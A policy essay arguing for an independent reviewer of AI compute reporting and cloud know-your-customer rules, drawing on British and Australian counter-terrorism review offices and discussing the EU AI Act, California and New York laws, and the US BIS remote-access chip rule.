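# Designing an independent reviewer for AI compute reporting and cloud oversight rules

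## What compute reporting and cloud oversight rules require

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the chips that supply it. Several governments now regulate AI partly by regulating compute. Compute reporting rules require developers or data-centre operators to tell an authority about very large training runs or chip clusters. Cloud oversight rules require companies that rent out chips over the internet to find out who their customers are, and in some cases to report them or turn them away.

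Much of the evidence on whether such rules work is secret, including developers' training methods and chip counts, cloud companies' customer lists, and what governments know about foreign buyers. Counter-terrorism law has long had the same problem, and the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States have each responded by creating an independent reviewer. This is a person or body outside the government's chain of command that sees the secret record, judges how a law works and publishes its findings, but cannot decide cases. No government appears to have appointed one for compute. The reviewer's job would depend on the rules, which differ more than their similar terms suggest.

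### Counting compute

A modern AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, chips repeatedly run text or other data through the model, measure its errors and slightly adjust the parameters. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation (FLOP), a calculation on numbers with a fractional part. The main AI laws count the total over all of training, so the figures are very large (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros).

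A developer can work out the total from the size of the model and of its training data. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to pass a token through the model and four more to calculate the corrections. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

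The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the number of seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. An outsider with a good guess at the chip count can attempt this calculation. The first method requires N and D, and many developers publish neither.

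Neither method specifies which compute to include in the total. Abandoned runs, generating text with one model to train another, and later fine-tuning all use compute, and counting them could put a developer near a legal threshold over it.

US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. TPP measures how fast hardware can compute, whereas a count such as 10^25 operations measures the total computation done, so a cluster has its full TPP before anyone has trained anything on it.

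Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test that until the model exists. They use compute as a stand-in because developers can estimate it in advance and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high compute threshold, the amount above which a legal duty applies, leaves nearly everyone else unregulated by the rule. The chips are also physical goods with few makers, which gives governments something to license. A compute threshold is still a proxy, so it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

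### Rules that bind developers

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the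 Commission's powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use internally.

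SB 53 uses an operation count to decide which developers it covers, but it does not require them to report that count. California therefore has a compute threshold without much compute reporting, while the EU has both. EU officials can check compliance by comparing the figure a developer reports with an estimate, but California officials first have to determine whether a company that has filed nothing was required to file.

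California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to the Californian law, including the 10^26-operation compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

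A model of Llama 3.1's size sits above the European line and below both American ones.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, instead approaches compute through the owners of the chips.

For years, American export law required a Chinese company to have a licence to receive an advanced American chip but let it rent the same chip in a third country without one. This gap came from BIS's own reading of its regulations. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that they did not cover supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud services, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule formally keeps that position but narrows it a great deal.

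The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a company to get a licence before exporting an advanced chip, re-exporting it or transferring it within a country if the company knows that the chip is going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. The rule does not directly license the contract to rent that computing power. Its text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents.

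Those customers are companies with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The test is where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, regardless of where the data centre is or where the customer signs the contract. A Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts as a Chinese customer even if it rents chips in Norway.

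"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. An earlier BIS rule on chip sales to China, from January 2026, covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to the law firm Pillsbury. About 570 chips at that ceiling would total 12,000,000 TPP, which is a substantial system but small compared with the clusters of the leading AI companies.

An operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. It is unclear how many of a global cloud company's facilities would count as one linked data centre, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies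 consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve customers from the listed countries separate from those that serve other customers.

The licence duty applies when the party moving the chips has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how they will be used. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The rule therefore calls for data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership and control. An operator that asks and gets a false answer is in a very different position from one that never asks, but many operators fall between the two because they make only limited inquiries.

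The duty also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its hardware for local customers and later starts renting above the threshold to a Chinese group, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence at that point, even if they had no role in the original sale. The usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply.

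BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers and posts for social media users, need no licence, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. The alternative is to "face future export restrictions". Counting from 19 November, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Under an interim final rule, a US agency makes a rule binding first and invites comments afterwards. The comment period for this rule runs until 19 January 2027. An operator can object to the threshold but must comply with it while BIS considers the comments, and has about four weeks between the close of comments and the licence deadline. BIS may revise the rule in that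 time but is not obliged to.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely than usual. Chips bound for American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier files reports. The rule therefore also contains a reporting duty, but it covers the movement of chips rather than training.

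The rule's authorship is unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, of never having seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS must interpret the rule, grant the licences and punish violations, but the reasons for choosing 12,000,000 and not 5,000,000 may be in the files of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a reviewer with access only to BIS could miss them.

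The rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were lawful. Operators who relied on the old opinions will presumably want someone other than the enforcing agency to review that question.

### Know-your-customer checks

The due diligence in the BIS rule derives from the older and broader idea of know-your-customer duties. Banks must establish who their clients are, where the money comes from and whether a transaction looks suspicious, and they must report what they find. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending these duties to compute providers.

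One argument for regulating rented compute is that the rules could be more precise than controls on chip sales, without burdening ordinary customers. A seller has little control over a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can meter how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any moment.

Egan and Heim asked the US government to work with industry to set a compute threshold that would cover only frontier model development, and to adjust it as the technology advanced. Above that threshold, providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They also wanted the government to develop enough expertise to run the scheme and to bring in other countries, since a customer refused in one country can look for a provider in another.

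The BIS rule is narrower than that proposal. It applies only to customers whose parent company has a particular nationality, so an American start-up or an American criminal could rent ten times the threshold without the rule applying. The threshold is fixed, whereas Egan and Heim wanted one that changes over time. The rule also requires operators to know about their customers but creates no general system of reporting to the government. Its one great advantage is that it is law. Both designs face the separate difficulty of how much a provider can observe about what a customer does with rented chips.

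### Proposals pending in December 2026

The Cloud Security Act has been before Congress since June 2026. On 8 December, Microsoft also backed customer checks. Its president, Brad Smith, published a blog post and a 65-page white paper, "AI Safety Can't Wait", and asked for a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*.

Two parts of Microsoft's five-part plan concern compute. Cloud providers that sell frontier-scale computing power would have to run know-your-customer checks, and the government could delay or stop the release of a frontier model it judged too dangerous. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that smaller models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would be exempt. Providers would also have to report potentially questionable behaviour by customers who develop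 AI on their machines. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to curb harmful AI development by rivals of the United States, and notes that Smith was renewing an earlier call.

Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, so the regulation it is asking Congress for would apply to Microsoft itself. It would also apply to Microsoft's competitors, and a company that screens its customers voluntarily risks losing some of them to a company that does not. This commercial motive does not make the proposal bad, but it is a reason for somebody to check where the "frontier-scale" threshold is set and which providers fall below it.

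The purpose of the checks needs the same attention. Screening to keep Chinese companies from training military models requires different questions for the customer, and different people to read the answers, than screening to catch anyone who is building something dangerous. A statute that mentions both purposes could leave providers unsure what counts as questionable and reviewers unsure what counts as success.

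On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their compute between safety research and advancing the technology. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a slightly finer division of compute into risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.

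Under the bill, the reports would lead to a cap on the compute that goes into building more capable systems. The Office of Emergency Services could set limits, require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Before taking any of these steps, regulators would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

SB 27 comes closest to full compute reporting, and it shows how much can depend on a definition. A team that trains a model to find flaws in other models' code could be doing safety research, product development, or quite possibly both. An evaluator can confirm that the team used the chips it reported, but the bill's verification system does not test whether the law defines its categories correctly.

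Some supporters of the bill have doubts about this part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the text, endorses the bill on grounds of urgency but expects "some very good objections to its key provisions". Mowshowitz admits that a year earlier, the fear of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been decisive against it. The commentary also reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other provisions but worries about caps set as fractions of a company's compute.

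A companion bill, AB 1, from assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. According to Mowshowitz, it would place evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the European figure. If it passes, California will have lowered its threshold tenfold within a year or two of first applying it. The legislature begins the main work of its new session on 4 January 2027, and both bills can still change.

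### How such rules go wrong

Some rules are too broad. The BIS rule depends on the customer's parent company and the capacity of the machines, and it applies regardless of what the customer is doing, with an exception only for recommender systems. A data centre needs a licence to rent 600 of the chips in the earlier example to a Chinese-owned company, whether that company models proteins to develop drugs or builds hacking tools. BIS decides case by case and can grant the licence, but the operator bears the delay and the legal fees, and may find it simpler to refuse all Chinese-owned customers. Licensing statistics would not include these refusals, so someone would have to ask the operators about them.

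Rules can also catch too little. A customer can rent 11,000,000 TPP from each of three unconnected providers. Each rental is below the threshold, and each provider may not know about the other two, but the customer has nearly three times the permitted amount. The customer would struggle to train one large model across three separate clusters, but could easily run a finished model that way. A parent company can hide behind a chain of owners that reasonable diligence fails to uncover. In California, a developer with billions in investment but little revenue avoids the extra duties of SB 53, however large its training run. Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from the same compute.

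The last danger is that the information collected could be used for other purposes. Compute rules create new records of who ultimately owns each large cloud customer, how much capacity it rents and, under SB 27, what a developer does with its machines from month to month. Trade negotiators, intelligence services, tax offices and rival firms would all find these records useful. SB 27 would give rivals some of this information by design, because the monthly reports are public. Microsoft's plan raises a harder case. A provider might report a customer for odd but lawful research, and the agency that collected the report might pass it to another agency, which uses it to deny a visa or a contract. The provider would not know, and the customer might never learn that the report existed.

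## What an independent reviewer is, and what it is not

For nearly fifty years, British governments have let an outsider, now called the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, read the secret files behind their terrorism laws and report publicly on how those laws are working. David Anderson described the job in a February 2014 lecture, *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, halfway through his six years in it. He identified three elements, each ordinary on its own. The government chooses a reviewer who is independent of it. The reviewer has unrestricted access to classified documents and to the officials who work with them. The reviewer's conclusions go promptly to Parliament and the public, whether or not ministers like them. Anderson knew of only two governments that accepted review on those terms.

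Any two of these elements are worth much less without the third. Suppose a university researcher estimates that Chinese groups rent far more computing power in Malaysia than the US export agency BIS meant to allow. The researcher is independent and publishes the estimate, but BIS can reply that its files show something different, and nobody outside the agency can check. Anderson called this "the age-old brush-off": if you had seen what I have seen, you would agree with me. An official inside BIS could read the files and publish a report, but readers could not tell whether a favourable verdict came from the evidence or from concern for the official's career. An independent adviser who saw everything and reported only to the minister might be completely frank, but the minister could ignore the advice, and the legislators voting on the rule a year later would not know about it.

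Independence is a matter of degree. The British reviewer mainly examines the powers of the Home Office, the interior ministry, which also pays the reviewer a daily rate and provides a room for reading secret papers. Anderson thought the best protection against pressure was that the post is part-time, so a barrister can hold it and keep practising. Ministers are careful in public to respect the reviewer's independence. In September 2026 the MP Jeremy Corbyn asked the Foreign Office which countries it had helped the reviewer to visit. The minister named no countries and replied that the reviewer deals with other countries independently of the government (UK Parliament, *Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation*, 2026).

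### From Shackleton to state threats

On 21 November 1974, bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It outlawed the Irish Republican Army (IRA), gave police wide powers to arrest people and check travellers, and allowed ministers to confine a person to Northern Ireland or to Great Britain. Parliament had to renew the act every six months, and later every twelve, to keep it in force, and it always did.

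By 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, wanted to reassure people who did not support the IRA but worried about civil liberties. That December the government commissioned Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how effective the law was and how it affected people's liberty. His terms of reference required him to accept that the country still needed such a law, so he could criticise how it worked but not question whether it should exist. After he reported in August 1978, the government cut the maximum detention at ports to seven days and began publishing quarterly statistics, which later reviewers relied on. It rejected his advice to let the offence of withholding information about terrorism lapse.

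Reviews became annual in 1984. Lord Jellicoe, who carried out the review after Shackleton's, had found Parliament's renewal debates brief and perfunctory. According to a history by University of Birmingham researchers, the Home Office minister Lord Elton offered a yearly review to head off an amendment that would have written a commission of inquiry into the new act. Elton said the reviewer would see sensitive security information and ministers' correspondence, and would look for changes in how officials used their powers. The reviewer would also need a strong reputation, because readers would have to trust conclusions based partly on evidence they could not see.

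A reviewer provides an informed judgement, but other informed people, including reviewers with the same access, may disagree with it. In 1987 Viscount Colville recommended that Parliament let the power to exclude people from part of the United Kingdom lapse. His successor, John Rowe, thought the power useful, and still did even after a new minister had leaned towards dropping it.

The Terrorism Act 2000 made the powers permanent and ended most of the annual renewals. Many in Parliament thought this made an annual report more necessary, and Lord Carlile agreed to write it on the morning of 11 September 2001. Today the Terrorism Act 2006 requires a minister to appoint a reviewer and lay the reviewer's reports before Parliament. Since 2015 the reviewer has had to report every year on the 2000 act but can choose which of several other terrorism laws to examine.

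In February 2024 Jonathan Hall, then the reviewer, also became the first Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, a post that covers laws on espionage and foreign interference. Hall's first annual report in that role came out in December 2025, according to the homepage of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. Rupert Jones, a former judge, took over both posts on 23 November 2026. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) describes the task in both as assessing whether the laws are fair, effective and proportionate. Jones will also review some sanctions for the Treasury and the Foreign Office. Sanctions are probably the part of the reviewer's present work closest to export controls on chips, because both restrict dealings with particular parties, often based on intelligence that those parties never see.

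### How a review is done

The reviewer starts by reading the files. Anderson spent about a day a week, and more when a report was due, in his room at the Home Office reading papers from civil servants, intelligence agencies and police. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which assesses the threat to the country, briefed him regularly, and he could question its assessments.

Files contain only what officials chose to write down, so the reviewer also watches them at work. Anderson observed port checks at 15 airports, seaports and railway terminals, and attended meetings on asset freezes and on restrictions for terrorism suspects. Hall wrote in the barristers' magazine Counsel that the power to question travellers at ports was "virtually impossible to understand" without visiting the ports, sitting with the police and asking questions.

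Anderson held no formal hearings. He talked to judges, prosecutors, intelligence chiefs, people the police had stopped or arrested, and people whose assets the government had frozen. A law professor sent him reading lists and a junior official arranged his visits, but he drew his own conclusions. The finished report goes to the Home Secretary, officials check it for information that could damage security, and the minister then lays it before Parliament. This last stage took up to three weeks for Anderson's reports and three to four months for Hall's.

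A dispute over secret evidence shows how the reviewer's access can matter. In 2011 the government proposed letting civil courts hear national security evidence that one side could not see. Ministers argued that some cases could not be resolved fairly otherwise. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights could not test this claim because the cases were secret, so it invited Anderson to give evidence. The first briefings he received did not answer his questions, and he told the committee publicly that he could not tell whether officials were being too cautious or did not have the evidence.

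After he complained in public, officials gave him full access to seven cases. His complaint was influential because he had no stake in the outcome. He concluded that a small number of claims did justify the procedure, although he could not say how many. He also argued that judges should decide when to use it, and Parliament eventually changed the bill accordingly. Members of both houses cited his evidence 87 times during the debates.

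A reviewer of the BIS rule could work similarly. They could read licence applications and the intelligence behind refusals, and spend several days with data-centre staff as they try to trace a customer's parent company. They could also interview customers whom operators had turned away. Those interviews might be the most useful part, since licensing records don't include refusals by operators.

### The Australian version

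The closest foreign equivalent to the British reviewer is the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, which Australia's parliament established through a single statute in 2010. By contrast, Blackbourn (2017), in *The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism*, found that the British reviewer's authority was spread over several laws and limited to those Parliament had chosen for review. Unlike the British reviewer, the Monitor can also compel people to give evidence and hand over documents.

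The Federal Register of Legislation's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2010), in the version in force in September 2021, let the Monitor review the "operation, effectiveness and implications" of Australia's counter-terrorism and national security laws without a request. The Monitor could also consider whether the laws protected individual rights, remained proportionate to the threat and were still necessary. This was a wider brief than Shackleton's, which took the need for the law as given. According to the Parliament of Australia (2025), an amending law of December 2025, the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025*, broadened the Monitor's powers to start reviews.

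The 2021 text also required the Monitor to assess whether officials were using these laws for purposes unrelated to terrorism and national security. A compute reviewer would need the same duty, because other agencies would want the records that compute rules create. The Monitor could not review how agencies set priorities or used resources, or consider individual complaints.

### Regulators, courts and other overseers

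A regulator and a court could both become involved in a dispute without doing a reviewer's work. Suppose a data centre in Singapore applies for a licence to rent 15,000,000 TPP of computing power to a Chinese-owned drug company, and BIS refuses. BIS is the regulator, and its decision binds the data centre. If the law allows the data centre to sue, a court can make a binding ruling on whether the refusal was lawful, but the judge hears only this case and the evidence that the two sides present.

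An inspector general would look at how the officials behaved, for example whether they followed their procedures or leaked the application to a competitor. In Australia, INSLM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the Monitor's office, explains that the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security examines the legality and propriety of what agencies do under existing laws and can investigate complaints. The Monitor recommends changes to those laws.

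A parliamentary committee could question the responsible minister and propose an amendment, but its members may not be able to see the intelligence behind the refusal. Australia's intelligence committee often recommends that the Monitor review a new security power, usually after three years.

Other experts would examine the companies. An auditor could check whether the data centre's stated TPP matched the chips in its building. An evaluator could test whether the drug company's model could design a toxin. A reviewer would read this licence refusal alongside all the others from that year and assess whether a limit of 12,000,000 TPP was stopping the right customers. The reviewer could recommend a different limit but could not grant the licence.

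In practice these roles overlap somewhat. Since 2012 the British reviewer has been able to check whether police follow the rules when they hold someone under the Terrorism Acts for more than 48 hours, which resembles an inspector's job. According to the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the reviewer cannot investigate particular incidents or provide redress for them, but the site also lists reports about single police operations and even single travellers. In such a report, the reviewer can use one incident to examine how a power works, but cannot give the person involved a remedy.

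### Two hard cases

California's AB 1 would place evaluators inside AI companies. An embedded evaluator might be independent of the company, see almost everything in it and be free to publish, which appears to satisfy Anderson's definition. But the evaluator sees the company's secrets and reports on the company's conduct, such as whether it tests its models properly and follows its own safety framework. It is not the evaluator's job to find out what California's Office of Emergency Services does with the incident reports it receives, or whether a threshold of 10^25 operations covers companies that pose little danger. If an evaluator thought the threshold was wrong, though, a reviewer would want to hear why.

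A verifier who certifies a developer's compute report works more closely with the law, because certifying the report means applying the law's definitions. Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 operations and counts only the final training run. A developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations. The logs show that 10,000 chips each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 26 days. That comes to about the reported figure, so the verifier certifies the report.

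The same developer also used 2 × 10^24 operations to generate training text with another model. The law did not count these operations, so the verifier was right to certify the report. Counting them would have brought the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. A reviewer would ask whether the law should leave out that kind of compute, and how many other developers finished just below the threshold. One person should probably not do both jobs, because poor certification is one way the law could fail, and the reviewer would then be judging their own work.

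### Whether a reviewer gives cover to bad powers

Anderson subtitled his lecture "Searchlight or Veil?" and accepted that a reviewer can be either. When a trusted person with access to the secrets says that a power is necessary, others find it harder to challenge. In 2011 a judge refused to let a challenge to the port power proceed, noting that Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed the need for the power. Carlile had also given qualified support to the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom the government could not deport, which the House of Lords later found incompatible with human rights. Anderson replied that a reviewer is one influence among many, and that the reports also give critics evidence they could not get themselves. His own reports first publicised the police's claim that they could copy the contents of travellers' phones without suspicion. The press took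 up the issue, and the government later amended a bill. Parliamentary committees and courts also used his reports when examining the port power. But the power attracted little political interest until August 2013, when police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, whom they suspected of carrying secret documents taken by Edward Snowden. Anderson's reply therefore depends on others being willing to use what the reviewer finds. Far fewer people follow chip licensing than terrorism law, so a compute reviewer's approval might go largely unchallenged.

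### Why compute rules might need a reviewer

The argument for a compute reviewer has three premises: the evidence is secret, governments make the rules quickly, and legislators cannot check them.

However, much of the secret evidence is commercial, and legislators could require companies to publish more of it, as California's SB 27 would. Another objection is that Anderson thought his office suited to an area where information is scarce and state power may conflict with civil liberties, but a cloud company that loses a contract suffers much less than a person in detention and can usually afford lawyers.

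The review of asset freezes is a partial answer, because those powers restrict property and the work is technical. The Treasury promptly adopted all 12 recommendations Anderson made on its procedures in his first three years. The objection about secrecy is fairly strong against a reviewer for California's current law, because that law relies heavily on what developers publish. It is weaker against a reviewer for the BIS rule, because the reasons for the 12,000,000 TPP limit may be in National Security Council files.

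There is clearer evidence that rules are made quickly, since BIS made its rule binding two months before the deadline for comments. Critics of a new office could say that the remedy for a hasty rule is an expiry date, and that an annual report may arrive after the agency has changed the threshold. British experience suggests that an expiry date is not enough. Parliament had regular chances to drop the 1974 powers and never did, and ministers introduced the annual review partly to make the renewal debates more useful. An expiry date can force legislators to vote, but they still need to know how the rule has worked. Late reports remain a problem, and a more serious one for AI than for port checks.

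Legislators may not be able to do the checking themselves. In 2012 the Joint Committee on Human Rights admitted that it was "wholly dependent" on Anderson for testing what the government said about intelligence sharing. Hall observed that most members of Parliament are unfamiliar with counter-terrorism but often have to debate new powers, sometimes at speed. Few of them are likely to know more about linked data centres. A reasonable objection is that a legislature should hire engineers and give more of its members access to secrets, rather than hand the work to someone unelected. Anderson recommended trusting members of Parliament with more classified information. But legal powers do not guarantee that access. Hall pointed out that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has statutory powers and still complained of poor cooperation from the agencies.

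The harder problem is technical knowledge. Hall and the three reviewers before him were barristers, trained to interpret statutes and question witnesses. That training would not equip them to judge whether 12,000,000 TPP is a sensible limit, and a lawyer who had read every secret file might understand the number no better than the legislators did.

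## Which questions the reviewer should answer

A reviewer can judge whether 12,000,000 TPP is a sensible limit only if the law lets them examine that question. Their remit determines which laws they cover, which tests they apply, and who decides what they examine next. It also affects what information they can see, because an official can decline a request that falls outside it.

### Which laws to cover

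Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws works from a list of statutes. In early 2014 the job was mainly to report each year on the general terrorism acts, restrictions on terrorism suspects and asset freezes. Anderson recommended in June 2012 that the reviewer also cover the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008. The government agreed in principle in March 2013 but had not made the change by the time of his lecture in February 2014. Parliament added to the list in 2015, and Blackbourn found two years later that the reviewer covered almost all of the country's anti-terrorism laws.

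In practice, Anderson was not strictly confined to the list. The plan for secret evidence in civil courts lay outside his statutory duties, but a parliamentary committee asked him about it. The Home Secretary had also confirmed in 2011 that he could carry out reviews that no statute required. These arrangements relied on goodwill, and a new reviewer of export rules might not find much of it at the Treasury or the National Security Council, which have less reason to share their files with someone they don't know.

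Blackbourn describes the Australian Monitor as able to review all of the country's counter-terrorism and national security laws. The Monitor's act, in the 2021 version on the Federal Register of Legislation, lists eight sets of provisions, from parts of citizenship law to a chapter of the Criminal Code. A further clause makes the remit general by adding any other national law "to the extent that it relates" to those provisions. By September 2021, parliament had amended the section containing the list eight times, sometimes only because an agency had changed.

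A list of the compute rules the reviewer covers is hard to write at the right level of generality. Naming the American export control statute would also make the reviewer responsible for machine tools and missile parts, while a list of individual rules would go out of date. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls on advanced chips in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and added a control on the parameters of certain AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. A reviewer with the rule on its list would have spent those 18 months responsible for a rule nobody was applying. Meanwhile, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear whether parts of the rule that had codified earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

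A list of statutes and rules can also omit the most important document. For example, BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud services was neither a statute nor a regulation.

The Australian clause on related laws would work better. If an energy regulator made data centres report their electricity demand, those figures would help show how many chips a site runs, so a compute reviewer should be able to ask for them. But nearly everything about a data centre relates to compute in some way, including its water permit and property tax, so an agency that wanted to resist could argue for months about which laws count as related.

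Defining the remit by subject would probably work better. The reviewer could cover any law, regulation, licence condition or official guidance that sets duties according to an amount of computing power, or that makes suppliers of computing power check, report or refuse customers. This would include the BIS rule, the thresholds in the EU and California, and Microsoft's proposed customer checks if Congress adopted them, but not the water permit. It would miss a future law that regulated models by their test results instead of compute, so the legislature should also be able to add laws by name.

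The division between governments limits what one reviewer can cover, whatever definition is used. The Australian Monitor reviews national laws but not state laws. An American federal reviewer could compare the BIS rule with California's SB 53 but would have no authority to review how state officials apply that law. California would need its own reviewer for that.

The Australian act also stops the Monitor from reviewing how agencies use their resources. That restriction shouldn't apply in full to a compute reviewer. If BIS took eight months to answer a licence application because it had too few engineers, the delay would be part of how the rule works, and the reviewer should be able to report it without auditing the whole agency.

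### Turning the usual tests into questions

A statute can leave the reviewer's tests vague. John Rowe, who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws in the 1990s, drew on the debates on the bill when he wrote in 2001 that his successor would have to review how the Terrorism Act 2000 had operated and whether the country still needed it. In Australia, a parliamentary committee that considered a bill for an "Independent Reviewer" wanted the bill to list both the laws under review and the criteria for judging them. The act governing the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor lists both, and its criteria include a law's operation, effectiveness, necessity and proportionality. The Monitor's website also lists consistency with Australia's international obligations.

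Australia has already applied such tests to duties on technology companies. In December 2018 it passed a law, usually called TOLA, that lets agencies require communications providers to help them access data. Three months later a parliamentary committee asked the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor to examine whether the law was necessary and proportionate. The Monitor (2020) recorded that the government had consulted only selected groups, that parliament had little time to examine the bill, and that many providers found this unsatisfactory. Cloud companies could make much the same complaint about the BIS rule.

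"Operation" and "effectiveness" are too general to investigate directly, so the reviewer of a compute rule should mainly ask who the rule caught and who it missed. Licence files contain only part of the answer. If BIS receives no applications in the first year, Chinese-owned customers might have stopped renting, as intended, but they might also have split their rentals among several providers, or data centres might be breaking the law. The reviewer would also need to sample customers outside the files, such as those renting slightly less than the limit and those that operators had turned away.

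A cluster of customers just under the limit would be a warning sign, as cash deposits just under a reporting limit are for a bank. It would not be proof, because chips come in standard quantities. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, usually comes in servers of eight. A customer can rent 94 full servers and stay below 12,000,000 TPP, but a 95th would exceed the limit. Some customers will stop at 94 to avoid a licence application, which is lawful, and others will stop there to hide a larger operation.

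Evidence about who a rule missed often comes from outside government. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips, which would be about 1,400 times the amount that triggers the remote-access rule. A reviewer with access to customs data and intelligence could test the estimate. If it held up, the reviewer might conclude that BIS should focus on stopping smuggling before refining the exact limit on rentals.

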